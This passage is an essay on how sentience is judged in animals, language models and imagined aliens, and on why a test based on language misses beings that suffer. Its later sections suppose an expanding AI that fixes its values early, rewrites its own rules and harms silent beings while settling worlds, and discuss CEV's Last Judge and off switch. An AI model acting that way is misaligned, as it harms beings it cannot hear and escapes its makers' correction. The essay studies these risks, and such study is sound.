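Brown and Birch agree that these experiments refute the idea that insects are "reflex machines". The favourite example is a digger wasp that inspected her burrow forty times, but they cite later work that found considerable flexibility in similar situations. They also accept that much of what a brain does with combined information, such as controlling posture, is unconscious. Nobody seems to have tested whether people can weigh pain against reward just as well unconsciously. Until someone does, the link between such choices and feeling is only plausible.

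A stronger objection comes from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with 302 nerve cells. When a damaging barrier of copper or fructose separates the worm from a smell that signals food, it is more likely to cross if the smell is strong and the barrier weak. It is also more likely to cross after a few hours without food. The worm therefore appears to weigh harm against reward, though its nervous system may be too simple for experience.

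Brown and Birch reply that it would be wrong to drop the test solely because this worm passes it. They want researchers to ask what kind of trade-off an animal makes and how. Some trade-offs are built in by evolution, so the animal need not compare anything. Certain parasitic wasps, for example, leave a patch of caterpillars with a probability that depends on how many they have met there, a fixed rule that gives good results on average. The bees look different because they used memories of two unlike things. Thirsty rats in an experiment by Michel Cabanac and a colleague also look different. They adjusted how much they drank to both the sweetness of the liquid and the temperature of the tunnel they crossed to reach it, so smoothly that the researchers could predict how much a rat would drink at a new combination.

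Cabanac thought that pleasure and displeasure serve as the common currency in such choices. Brown, in an earlier commentary, doubted that even humans have a common currency. Severe pain may instead take over attention and make it harder to weigh anything else. If so, an animal in agony could do badly on the fifth criterion because of the pain, so a failed trade-off test is poor evidence that an animal feels nothing.

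### Acting before the question is settled

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch proposes that governments protect animals that may be sentient without waiting for proof. He calls an animal a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if enough is known to design protections for it. He would then have panels of ordinary citizens judge which precautions are proportionate to the risk. Britain had already acted this way in 1993, when it protected the common octopus in laboratories although its advisers thought the evidence fell short of certainty.

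McClelland objects that the proposal needs a threshold, and that estimates of sentience may be too uncertain to show which side of it a being falls on. If the threshold were 5% and the best estimate lay somewhere between 1% and 40%, we could not tell whether the rule applied. His main target is AI, and he thinks assessing animals is easier, though still extremely difficult. He also points out that precautions can waste resources that could have helped beings known to be sentient. Restricting the principle to cheap measures limits the waste, but if the animals do feel, they may deserve far more than cheap measures provide.

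Many practical decisions do not depend on these objections. Some fishers tear off a crab's claws and throw the crab back alive. Birch and colleagues have high confidence that this causes suffering, and the UK banned it from 1986 until 2000. *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2025) defends the general approach. It starts from the widely accepted idea that people should not take excessive risks of causing gratuitous suffering, so the remaining dispute is over which risks are excessive.

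Birch also helped to launch the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness in April 2024, which hundreds of researchers and philosophers have signed. Its signatories agree that there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. They consider it irresponsible to ignore this possibility in decisions that affect an animal. In *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, Birch (2025) takes the declaration as a sign that scientific opinion is moving towards what most pet owners already believe.

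A critic can fairly object that signatures record opinion and add no evidence, and that pet owners are hardly neutral judges. "Realistic possibility" has no number attached, so two signatories could agree on the words while one means 2% and the other 60%. The statement about irresponsibility is a moral claim, and scientific expertise gives it no special authority. Some scientists also dispute the evidence itself. Sinmez and colleagues cite Arshavsky, who argues that nobody can infer animal consciousness from behaviour alone and that researchers must identify the mechanisms in the nervous system. But theories of consciousness disagree about which mechanisms produce experience, so researchers don't yet know which ones to look for.

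### Which markers work on an unfamiliar body?

A nonverbal marker is a feature of body or behaviour, other than language, that counts as evidence of sentience. Markers that use drugs depend most on shared ancestry. Lidocaine works on an octopus because it blocks channels that nerve cells use to fire, and channels of this general type are older than animals. Other drugs work less well across species. Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*, injected acid into one of a crab's legs. The crabs rubbed the leg and held it off the floor, and some cast it off, but giving them morphine beforehand did not reduce these responses. In a being with an entirely different chemistry, no known painkiller might work, and we could learn nothing from that about what it felt.

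The first three criteria concern nerve cells and brains, but they can be restated as functions: the body detects damage, some part of it combines information from several sources, and the two are connected. Birch and colleagues partly did this when they replaced the "higher" brain centres of the 1991 list with "integrative" ones. Shared ancestry also allows scientists to extend a finding from one species to its relatives, as the law did for the nautilus. They couldn't do this for a being unrelated to anything on Earth.

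Weighing harm against reward, protecting an injury and learning from harm are all things a being does, whatever it is made of. An observer could look for these behaviors in a being with a very strange body, but only after finding out what damages it and what it needs. Elwood, for example, could test how much a hermit crab valued a shell because he already knew which shells the crabs preferred.

Language models show how easily these functional markers can be imitated. In 2024 Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues, including Birch, had language models play a game for points and told them that the best-scoring option came with pain of a stated intensity. Several models gave up points once the stated pain was high enough. This resembles the crab leaving its shell, but the models were given only the word "pain" and a number. Their training text contains many descriptions of people avoiding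 pain, so they could have learned the pattern from it.

If an artificial system can perform a function and there is no independent evidence that the system has experiences, Sinmez and colleagues count the function as evidence of information processing but not as sufficient evidence of feeling. This rule is sensible for any single marker, but applying it to all markers together would leave an unfamiliar being with no way to show that it suffers, since engineers can probably reproduce almost any function in some form.

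Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, explain why the same evidence convinces some people and not others. They distinguish five levels at which consciousness might depend on a system's organisation: its behaviour, its computations, its physical causal structure, its biology, and its interactions with its environment. For current language models, they calculated probabilities of consciousness from below 1% to roughly 80%, depending on which level they assumed to matter and how they read the evidence. They present this range to show how much the assumptions matter, not as a measurement. In their model, evidence about fine-grained organisation counts for more than evidence about surface behaviour, which makes sense because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

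McClelland suggests a way around part of the difficulty. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so we know that they don't experience colour, whether or not they are conscious. In the same way, researchers could ask whether a being has states that *would* feel good or bad if it were conscious. If it has none, it cannot suffer. He designed this test for AI, but it doesn't depend on the being's chemistry or ancestry. Identifying such states may be harder than he hopes, though. Sinmez and colleagues describe a study of the worm *C. elegans* in which researchers could tell from nerve activity which chemical the worm was sensing, but found no common pattern that separated attractive chemicals from repulsive ones. Limits of the method may have hidden one.

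The origin of a being's behaviour also affects how well it serves as evidence of feeling. Unlike a language model, an octopus has learned nothing from human writing about pain, nor would any creature that evolved without contact with us. If such a creature tended its wounds and gave up food to escape harm, a sceptic could not say that it was copying humans. They would have to argue that, like the worm perhaps, it weighs harm without feeling it.

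## Which alien beings would fail a language test?

Astronomers who look for minds near other stars cannot watch a creature tend its wounds. They have only light and radio waves to study, so they can find only beings that send signals or build things large enough to notice. Their field, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), in practice defines intelligence as the ability to send signals between stars, which nobody on Earth could do before radio.

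### A definition made for telescopes

In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed looking for radio signals from other civilizations, and the astronomer Frank Drake soon began listening for them in a search called Project Ozma. Radio suited the search because it crosses the space between stars easily and there is little natural noise at microwave frequencies. According to *Life, the Universe, and SETI in a Nutshell* (Tarter, 2004), about 100 searches followed over the next four decades, most of them for communication signals. In that paper Jill Tarter, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, defined intelligence as "the ability to construct and operate large transmitters". She admitted that her definitions reflected human biases, but thought nobody could do much about that before discovering life of another kind.

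Tarter and Miller explain in *Detecting Intelligence* that the definition is practical "because this is what can be detected". Tarter later wanted to drop the name SETI. In *'Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence' Needs a New Name, SETI Pioneer Says*, she says that astronomers can't define intelligence or detect it from a distance, and that they use technology as a proxy.

In *Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature* (Wright, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018), a committee that included Tarter defined intelligence, in the acronym SETI, as the ability to deliberately engineer technology that astronomers might detect. The committee warned that intelligence is a much broader idea than technology and advised against using the two words as synonyms elsewhere. It was not claiming that beings without transmitters have no minds. Drake's equation for estimating the number of detectable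 civilizations also separates the two ideas, with one factor for the share of inhabited planets where intelligence arises and another for the share of those planets where detectable signals are produced.

Astronomers call any detectable sign of technology a technosignature. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018) quotes Tarter's earlier remark that finding one would permit us to infer that intelligent technologists existed at some time. The remark implies that technology is sufficient for intelligence, much as Turing thought good conversation was sufficient for thinking, but not that technology is necessary.

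Our own history shows that a lack of signals is weak evidence against thinking beings. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, but our radio signals have been strong enough for nearby stars to pick up for only about 100 of them. An observer who checked the Earth at a random moment in those 300,000 years would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of hearing us. If the same were true of thinking species in general, and a planet had a 50% chance of having one, then by the formula used earlier for silent beings, finding no signal would lower that chance only to about 49.99%.

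The definition has still affected what scientists study. DeMarines (2026), in *Signs and Signatures of Intelligence*, complains that it reduces the study of intelligence to the study of technosignatures and leaves out everything minds do before they can build a transmitter. At a large astrobiology conference in 2026, she counted 23 sessions on signs of life, one on signs of technology and none on intelligence itself, which only one abstract addressed. She proposes searching for "noosignatures", the structured traces that minds leave behind. A worked flint, for example, is recognisable as worked long after its maker is forgotten. Such a search would include toolmakers without radios, though it would still miss a creature that thinks or suffers but makes nothing.

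### From a search rule to a moral rule

The categories astronomers use for searching can easily become the ones other people use to plan what to do after a detection. *Cutting the Ethical Pie for Engaging ETI*, by the theologian Peters, describes a declaration of principles for what to do after detecting extraterrestrial intelligence, and a separate set of principles, by Margaret Race and Richard Randolph, for non-intelligent life. Under the second set, explorers should respect an alien ecosystem and not substantially alter it. Peters takes "non-intelligent life" to mean microbes. But if intelligence means the ability to build a transmitter, an alien grazing animal that feels pain is also non-intelligent, and the principles would protect its ecosystem but include nothing about its pain.

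Ćirković and Katić (2022) make a similar slip in *Extraterrestrial intelligence and moral standing*. They argue that we have a duty to support SETI because some aliens may be morally better than we are and could teach us. They sort beings into non-persons, who cannot reason morally; persons, who can but don't always act on that reasoning; and "post-persons", who always do. In their view, species that can't control their aggression will probably destroy themselves, so in the long run the survivors will be post-persons. They conclude that, apart from us and our descendants, "all the remaining beings with moral standing" will be post-persons.

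The conclusion doesn't follow unless non-persons have no moral standing. Animals don't build nuclear weapons, so an alien equivalent of a cow would not be among the species that destroy themselves. It would still be there, but the conclusion leaves it out. Ćirković and Katić never argue that such an animal doesn't count. They are writing about beings worth learning from, so it is reasonable to concentrate on those who can reason and communicate. The problem arises when those beings are treated as the only ones who matter.

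In Orson Scott Card's novel *Speaker for the Dead* (1986), a character sorts foreigners into people from another country, people from another planet, members of another species whom we accept as human, and "varelse", with whom no conversation is possible. All animals are varelse. Some varelse may be intelligent and self-aware, but nobody could know. In a later novel in the series, characters who want to destroy a dangerous species argue about which class it belongs to. Card's character also says that the difference between the last two classes depends on who is judging, not on the creature being judged. The same is true of a language test, since an alien could change class if somebody found a better translator.

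### Four ways for a conversation to fail

The table lists what a conversation requires besides two minds and, for each requirement, which beings would fail a language test because they don't meet it. A being can appear in more than one row.

| Being | What it may have | Assumption that breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Language | Anyone who can talk will talk to us |
| Nonverbal | Feelings, but no language | Anyone with a mind can put what is in it into signs |
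| Collective | A mind spread over many bodies | Each mind has one speaker, and each speaker is one mind |
| Very fast or slow | Language, feelings or both | A reply comes while the other side is still listening |

### Beings that do not answer

People who search for alien radio signals assume that aliens want to announce themselves, that they would use roughly our technology, and that we could understand their message. Djorgovski (2025), in *Imagining the Alien*, thinks this combination is highly unlikely. He points out that people have always expected aliens to use the latest human invention. When radio was new, Guglielmo Marconi thought Martians were sending him the letter M in Morse code.

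A being with a rich language might fail a language test because it has no interest in us. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*, an alien ship passes through the solar system without responding to any attempt to contact it. Other beings might keep quiet out of fear, or live in an ocean under ice and never have thought of radio. Humans are fairly quiet too. We have listened for decades, but Wright and colleagues describe deliberately sending messages as controversial, and Tarter considers the possibility that everybody is listening and nobody is transmitting.

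Descartes's premise that animals "would express their thoughts" to us if they had any is much weaker for aliens. He was thinking of dogs, which live in our houses and want things from us. A distant civilization has no such reason to make itself understood. Scientific American's *Life as We Don't Know It* cites a 2020 search of 1,327 nearby stars that found no candidate signals. This is some evidence against powerful transmitters aimed at us, but hardly any against civilizations that don't try to contact others.

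Silent beings are the easiest of the four kinds to find by other means. Djorgovski notes that any civilization that uses energy gives off waste heat. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) reviews many such signs, including objects in orbit and industrial effects on a planet's atmosphere. These searches could find beings that don't want to talk, but only if those beings use technology. An explorer who landed among silent beings would see them talking to one another, even if they refused to talk to the explorer.

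### Beings with nothing to say

A nonverbal alien would fail a language test even if it were friendly, close by and curious about us, because it has no language. Listening longer or on a different frequency would not change that. The alien might still be in pain. The nonverbal markers that scientists use for crabs and octopuses could help us find out, but nobody can check for them with a telescope.

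Broadening the idea of a signal helps only a little. *A Firefly-inspired Model for Deciphering the Alien* (2025) models alien communication on firefly flashes instead of human radio, a useful reminder that communication needn't resemble ours. But fireflies flash to communicate with each other, so this broader idea still leaves out behavior like wincing, which doesn't serve to communicate. Even a song may leave nothing to find, since, as DeMarines notes, whale song fades in the water unless somebody records it.

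Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* (1961) imagines a more difficult case, an ocean that covers a whole planet and builds enormous structures out of itself. Generations of scientists study it from a station above the surface. After the scientists bombard it with X-rays, living copies of people they remember appear on board. The ocean is evidently reacting to the scientists, but they can't tell whether the copies are a gift, an experiment, a punishment or nothing of the kind.

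In the novel, the ocean responds to what people do, but nobody can find any meaning in its responses. Responsiveness and understandable meaning usually go together, and the novel separates them, though it isn't evidence about what exists. A language test would record only that nobody could find meaning. Someone deciding whether to use X-rays again would want to know whether the X-rays hurt the ocean, and might be able to find that out without ever learning what the visitors were for.

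### Who speaks for a swarm?

A collective being is one whose mental life, if it has one, belongs to a group of separate bodies. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that many people are already committed to taking such beings seriously. His argument is aimed at materialists, who hold that we are conscious because the matter in us is organised in the right way. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues roughly as follows:

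1. Rabbits are conscious.
2. Aliens that evolved naturally and behave much as we do would be conscious, however strange their bodies.
3. Some of these aliens could have minds spread over separate pieces, or made up of smaller animals.
4. Simpler aliens of the same sort, about as clever as rabbits, would be conscious too.
5. The United States is a spread-out thing with the same kinds of abilities, since it takes in information, keeps track of itself and acts on its goals.

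So a materialist should think that the United States is probably conscious, over and above the consciousness of the people in it.

Schwitzgebel supports the third step with two invented species. The "Sirian supersquids" have brains distributed among a thousand tentacles that communicate by light. They can send detached tentacles hunting across the sea while remaining one mind with one stream of experience. The "Antarean antheads" look like woolly mammoths and are excellent at conversation, but their heads and humps contain ten million tiny insects instead of neurons. An anthead can love Shakespeare although none of its insects knows who he was. He thinks refusing to call these creatures conscious would be prejudice against bodies with gaps between their parts.

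Both species talk, so they would pass a language test. Schwitzgebel's "squidbits", which are related to the supersquids but only as clever as rabbits, would fail it. So would the insects inside an anthead, each of which has its own senses and nervous system. An anthead could agree to an operation that would kill a tenth of its insects, but the million insects that would die, which may be able to suffer, would have no say.

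A language test could miss a group mind if people attribute the group's words to its members. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *New Paper in Draft*, credits the United States with "complex linguistic behavior", including reports on and criticisms of itself. Yet when a government publishes a report on the state of the nation, readers assume the words belong to the officials who wrote them. That may well be correct, but people would presumably treat an alien swarm the same way, which might be a mistake. Schwitzgebel leaves open whether to accept his conclusion or reject materialism instead.

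The obvious escape for a materialist is to deny that a conscious thing can have conscious parts. Hilary Putnam stipulated something like this about pain in the 1960s, because he thought it absurd that a swarm of bees could feel pain as a single being. Schwitzgebel complains that Putnam gave no other reason, and he borrows a counterexample from Ned Block. If tiny conscious creatures moved into your brain and each did the work of one neuron, you would behave exactly as before, but on Putnam's rule you would no longer be conscious.

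François Kammerer offers a more careful rule in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*. He holds that a whole lacks a conscious state if it would have the abilities that state requires only because some of its parts consciously think about the whole. The United States works as it does because its citizens have ideas about the United States and what it should do. If they were replaced by beings with no such ideas, it would stop behaving like a country. The insects in an anthead don't think about the anthead, and plain neurons could do their job. So Kammerer can say that antheads are conscious and the United States isn't. His rule also allows a being made of Block's tiny creatures to be conscious, because the creatures don't think about the being they make up.

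Schwitzgebel replied in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the rule may not exclude all real groups of people, that it seems invented to avoid an unwelcome result, and that it makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members. I think the last objection is the most serious, though Kammerer could answer that it would be stranger if such details never mattered.

For aliens, their agreement matters more than their dispute, because both allow that a crowd of small conscious animals could make up one conscious being. So explorers who found a colony of insect-like creatures could not assume that the insects were the only conscious beings there. But we are confident about antheads largely because they can hold a conversation. If they couldn't, an anthead would be a mammoth-shaped hive full of insects, and it would be much less clear whether it was one being, ten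 million or both. Here Schwitzgebel relies on the comparison with rabbits, which gives weaker support than conversation does.

*Alien life as information structures* (McNamara, 2026) proposes looking for group minds by measuring whether a group carries information that none of its members has. The proposal is speculative, and ordinary human teams show the effect to some degree. This measurement might help show that a colony works as a unit, but it wouldn't show that the colony feels anything.

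The opposite mistake is to take many minds for one. In Card's earlier novel *Ender's Game*, an alien queen controls workers that have no minds of their own, and she kills human crews without realising that each human is a separate person. A visitor like her might ask to speak to humanity and take the first person's answer as everyone's.

### Beings on another clock

Antheads take about ten times as long as we do to think. In one of Jones and Bergen's five-minute Turing tests, an anthead would manage about as much as a person does in thirty seconds. A patient partner could allow for that, but a much larger difference in speed would make the conversation unrecognizable. A being that lived a million times more slowly than we do would need nearly four months to make a remark that takes us ten seconds, and we would probably mistake it for weather or geology. To a being that lived a million times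 faster, our ten-second greeting would seem to last nearly four months, and it might never realize that it was hearing a sentence.

A language test checks for a reply within a period that its designer chooses to suit humans. Scientific American's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Find Alien Intelligence?* mentions a fungus in Oregon that covers ten square kilometres and is between 2,000 and 9,000 years old. Few people would say it has a mind, and I know of no reason to, but if something that old did have thoughts, an afternoon of questions would be a poor way to discover them. Observers might learn more by speeding up years of recordings, as botanists speed up footage to see how plants move.

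Distance has the same effect on beings that live at our own pace. A reply to a radio message sent to a planet 1,000 light years away would take at least 2,000 years to arrive. The two sides also have to exist at the same time. Tarter reasoned that technological civilizations will overlap in our galaxy only if they last for a significant part of its history of about ten billion years. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) adds that if technology keeps accelerating, the period in which one civilization uses methods that another can detect may shrink to decades. Two species that both use language could then fail to detect each other.

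### When the visitors do the testing

Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022), in *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans*, consider the reverse problem of whether aliens would recognize our intelligence. Visitors who had crossed interstellar space would have better technology than ours, but they would not necessarily understand us or even see that we are intelligent, as people tend to assume they would. We don't fully understand the minds of other mammals, and we seldom think of fish as intelligent at all. Visitors might see us as we see fish. Human intelligence may have evolved to make up for our lack of claws, speed and other defences, and a species that solved those problems differently might not count our solution as intelligence. In that case, the visitors would not recognize our radio signals, our art or even our mathematics as anyone's work.

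The last part is hard to believe. We can recognise a wasps' nest without thinking wasps are clever, so visitors could recognise a city as something animals had built without being impressed by the animals. The weaker claim is much more plausible and is enough for the reversal. If the visitors tested us by sending signals suited to their own senses and speed, we would fail for the same reasons that silent or slow aliens fail our tests.

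Szocik and Abylkasymova argue that we would be better off if alien visitors did not recognise us as intelligent. On one well-known theory, every intelligent species tries to destroy the others before they can do the same to it. Visitors who saw no intelligence here would have no such motive. They might even protect us along with the rest of Earth's life, much as space agencies try not to contaminate Mars. But they might also kill people while landing and care no more than we do about insects on a road, or destroy all simple life in case it became dangerous later.

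The optimistic part depends on the claim that such visitors would never harm us intentionally, since nothing here would attract or threaten them. The comparison with fish counts against this, because people rarely see fish as rivals or as intelligent, yet deliberately catch enormous numbers of them. Szocik and Abylkasymova do not seem certain either, since they end by advising us to avoid detection in case the visitors tie moral status to intelligence "as humans have done".

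If alien visitors used a similar test to decide whether we mattered, we would want to tell them that they were asking the wrong question. We can be hurt, and that gives them a reason to be careful whether or not they find our mathematics interesting. We could hardly say this sincerely while using the same rule on others. The argument doesn't prove the rule false, since someone could think that it is correct and that we would be unlucky. But most of us would not accept that our screams didn't matter because a visitor couldn't understand them.

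### What would we owe them?

A theory of moral status on which only humans count excludes all alien life, while one on which every living thing counts protects even alien microbes and perhaps their surroundings. An excluded organism may still get some protection if it is useful to beings that do count, or if they value it for its own sake, as people value whales they will never see. A silent ocean could be protected this way, but only as long as somebody cared about it.

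Peters ranks aliens by rational intelligence. He doesn't defend this choice but adopts it because he finds it everywhere in the discussion. His three classes are these:

- Inferior aliens are owed concern for their welfare, on the model of our concern for animals. This "trumps exploitation, though it would not entirely exclude it".
- Peers are owed dignity. We should treat them as ends in themselves and trade with them as equals.
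- Superior aliens are owed dignity too, and gratitude if they help us.

To rank strangers by intelligence, we usually have to communicate with them. A peer that never answered could look inferior and lose its claim to dignity just because it kept quiet. Peters finds a worse problem. If dignity depends on intelligence, aliens far more intelligent than we are could rule us, and we couldn't object that we are their equals. He calls this a "blind alley". It is a good reason not to base dignity on intelligence, and I think it counts equally against his own treatment of the inferior class.

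Singer starts from suffering. In *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights?* (2017), an essay for Nautilus, he describes asking his students whether it would have been acceptable for scientists to kill and dissect E.T., the alien in Steven Spielberg's film, for research. They unanimously say no, so they accept that a being needn't be human to matter morally. But E.T. learns to speak English, so someone who thinks moral status depends on language can agree with the students. Singer therefore needs the species-overlap argument to rule out a threshold of intelligence or communication.

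He admits that suffering would be harder to recognise in aliens than in animals. Where there are reasonable grounds to think that a being may suffer, he would give it the benefit of the doubt, with a discount for uncertainty. If a mine would injure 1,000 alien grazers, each with a 10% chance of feeling pain, the discounted harm would equal that of injuring 100 animals that certainly feel it. This handles nonverbal beings better than a rule that requires speech, provided someone can justify the 10% estimate.

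Singer's principle is less clear about beings that experience time at a different rate and about beings made up of smaller ones. He says only the intensity and duration of suffering matter. An hour of pain might feel like six minutes to an anthead that does everything ten times more slowly, and he doesn't say which duration counts. If the ten million insects inside it can also suffer, hurting the anthead might mean hurting one being or ten million and one.

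## Would an expanding civilization or AI that relied on the test neglect them?

Suppose a civilization, or an AI acting for it, gives moral status only to beings that pass a language test, and then spreads to places inhabited by beings that can suffer but fail the test. Under that rule, their suffering would give it no reason to change its plans. It is less clear that anyone would adopt such a rule, that these beings would be in the way, or that nothing else would protect them.

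Few people openly defend the language test. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) surveys writing on the ethics of alien life. The majority view there is that only sentient beings have moral status, though some would protect all life, and precaution is a dominant theme. In Scientific American's *Astroethics and Cosmocentrism*, Steven Dick, a former chief historian of NASA, describes an ethic that values only reasoning beings but argues for a broader one. A civilization is more likely to adopt a language test by accident, by choosing a way of dealing with strangers that only speakers can use.

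Even in a universe without alien life, an expanding civilization or AI could itself create beings that the test leaves out. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, points out that settlers could spread animal life, either deliberately, by making a planet habitable, or accidentally, if microbes on a badly cleaned spacecraft eventually evolved into creatures that can feel. An AI might also create programs that suffer while doing some internal job and have no way of telling anyone.

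Other motives might still keep the settlers away. Space agencies already try not to contaminate planets that might harbour life, which Dick compares to giving alien microbes rights that microbes on Earth don't have. But he expects human health to take priority in any conflict, and writes that "no guidance exists" on what to do if somebody finds microbes. If a creature is safe only because scientists want an uncontaminated sample, it loses that protection once they have one.

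### Why the mistake would last

If a language test misses a species because of a bad translation or a noisy signal, a second attempt may well find it, but no number of attempts will find a species that has no language. A civilization that used the same test everywhere would miss such species everywhere, and checking its results with the same test would only confirm them.

A civilization that used different rules in different places would have some chance of noticing that it was neglecting these beings. Britain's recent animal welfare Act covers crabs and octopuses, and other countries can see what burdens it creates and decide whether to copy it. If one AI made every decision, or all settlers followed one protocol, there would be no other rules to compare the results with.

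Some of the people whom earlier tests wrongly excluded got a hearing because they recovered and could speak for themselves, or because a parent such as Jill Lawson spoke for them. No member of a species without language could describe what settlers had done to it, so the settlers would hear no complaints whether or not they were causing harm.

Even if an expanding civilization or AI discovered its mistake, it might be too late to undo it. If settlers learn after 200 years that the animals they displaced could feel pain, they can do nothing for a species that has died out. Extinction would also make the mistake harder to discover, because researchers could no longer observe whether the animals tend their wounds.

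Correction could be harder still if an AI's designers fixed its values early. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) expected a time when "the last decision is made and the AI set irrevocably in motion". He wanted the programmers to have an off switch until then and the AI to be able to rewrite its own rules afterwards. The second safeguard works only if something prompts the AI to rewrite them. If it did so by consulting beings that can express a view, it would receive no objections from the beings it was harming that can't.

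### A thousand worlds

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a language test could miss. In it, 400 of 1,000 inhabited worlds hold moral patients, and 20 of those 400 have a species that can converse. The test finds 90% of the conversing species, or 18 of the 20, and never gives a positive result on the other 600 worlds, which have only life that feels nothing, such as microbes. It therefore misses 382 of the 400 worlds with moral patients, two because it fails to detect a species that can converse and 380 because no species there can.

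Suppose the civilization adds a second test that looks for nonverbal markers, such as protecting an injury or giving up food to avoid harm. This test finds moral patients on half of the 382 worlds that the language test missed, and it wrongly reports them on 20% of the 600 worlds that have none.

| Method | Worlds with moral patients found | Worlds with moral patients missed | Other worlds spared needlessly |
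|---|---|---|---|
| Language test | 18 | 382 | 0 |
| Perfect language test | 20 | 380 | 0 |
| Language test plus nonverbal test | 209 | 191 | 120 |

Perfecting the language test saves two more worlds, while adding a mediocre test of a different kind saves 191. But with the second test, the settlers also needlessly leave 120 other worlds unsettled, so they give up 311 worlds to protect 191. That is worthwhile if settling a world with moral patients is more than about 1.6 times as bad as leaving a world unsettled. If the second test had found only a tenth of the missed worlds, the settlers would have given up 158 worlds to protect 38, and settling a world with moral patients would have to be about four times as bad for the test to be worthwhile.

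The result depends heavily on the assumption that only 20 of the 400 worlds have a conversing species. If 360 did, the language test alone would find 324 and miss 76. Earth's history suggests that even 20 may be too high. Animals with brains have existed for more than 500 million years, far longer than humans. If animals could feel for most of that time, a visitor arriving at a random moment would very probably have found animals that could feel but none that could converse. One planet is weak evidence, though, and nobody knows how long a species with language usually lasts.

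Counting worlds also makes the language test look better than it is, because a species that converses will usually share its planet with others that don't. Aliens who signed a treaty with us in 1950 would have learned that Earth had moral patients, but the treaty would probably have done nothing for hens.

### Rules that never mention language

Designers might have an AI settle conflicts by bargaining among the parties. In standard bargaining models, no party accepts a deal that leaves it worse off than it would be if the talks failed. Suppose two civilizations want a planet worth 100 units to them in total, and fighting over it would leave each with 20. They might reasonably agree to take 50 each. If the planet's grazing animals lost 30 units of welfare as a result, the calculation would not include that loss, because the animals had made no offer and could not threaten anyone.

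Trade works the same way. A settler can buy land from someone who can name a price, but a burrowing animal cannot sell its burrow. Either civilization could still care about the animals and bargain on their behalf, but it would have to accept less of something else.

Requiring consent protects beings who can't answer only if silence counts as refusal. Under "settle unless the inhabitants object", the settlers in the example would have to ask on 18 worlds and could take the other 982. Under "settle only if the inhabitants agree", they could never settle those 982. That protects all 382 worlds with undetected moral patients, but it also permanently closes 600 worlds that have none. Settlers are unlikely to choose the second rule, and the first, though it doesn't mention language, treats a being's inability to object as permission.

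### Whose wishes would the AI follow?

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do if its makers could reliably give it any goal they liked. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. It would then act on those wishes where they agree. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so his volition is to have box B.

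Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

An AI that read people's real wishes in this way wouldn't need them to say anything, but it would read only human wishes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of the idea, includes very young children and tribes that have never heard of AI, but excludes every other species. It gives several reasons for leaving out mammals. People may be wrong to think that mammals matter, and if they are right, their extrapolated wishes will protect mammals anyway. Animals' extrapolated wishes might be dreadful. Since not everybody cares about animals, it seems fair that those who do should use some of their own influence to protect them.

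The answers about whether to include all intelligent beings in the universe are similar, but a more revealing one is that those beings "aren't here to protest" and withdraw their political support.

A being can matter without having a vote, so leaving grazing animals out of the consultation doesn't mean the AI would neglect them. If well-informed, kinder humans would want to protect them, the AI would do it. The point about protest is much weaker, because it only gives a reason to listen to those who can make trouble. Arbital doesn't apply it consistently either, since it includes powerless people partly because ignoring them would be unkind and partly because they will be present in the future. Both reasons also apply to animals on a world the AI is about to settle, provided they survive.

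Moret asks readers to imagine an AI that consults only men, or only the chief executive of the company that built it. Men with enough time to reflect might treat women fairly, but nobody would accept that risk when the AI could consult women too. Moret thinks leaving out sentient nonhumans is riskier, because humans have cared much less about animals than about each other, and he cites factory farming as evidence.

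A defender of CEV can reply that extrapolation is meant to remove ignorance and bad habits, so present behaviour is weak evidence of what people would want afterwards. This is fair, but it also means nobody can be confident about the outcome. Yudkowsky himself took seriously the possibility that most of humanity would turn out to be selfish. Such a majority might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent sentient beings and torture them.

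He refused to rule this out by writing in a list of rights. If programmers could fix the answer in advance, he argued, so could programmers from al-Qaeda. He suggested instead that a "Last Judge" look at the result and be able to stop it. Arbital describes a longer procedure:

1. The AI extrapolates the wishes of everyone on Earth.
2. The extrapolated wishes of those who contributed to the project approve or reject the result.
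3. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of people's wishes that would ignore others if they had unchecked power.
4. The contributors' wishes approve or reject the second result, and if they reject it too, the AI shuts down.

This helps silent beings only if the contributors' extrapolated wishes include caring about them.

Arbital also argues that vegans wouldn't need to seize control of the AI to protect animals. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world of such plenty, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. This argument is convincing about cruelty for its own sake, but less so about settlement, where people may badly want the land and harm the animals only as a side effect.

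Giving weight to strong minorities can also be dangerous. In 2023 Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to one version of the bargaining, in which each person would have a random chance of becoming dictator if talks failed. Suppose 1% of people sincerely wanted everyone else to suffer, and the suffering would be 100 times as bad as a good future is good. The other 99% might then give up almost everything to avoid a 1% chance of that suffering.

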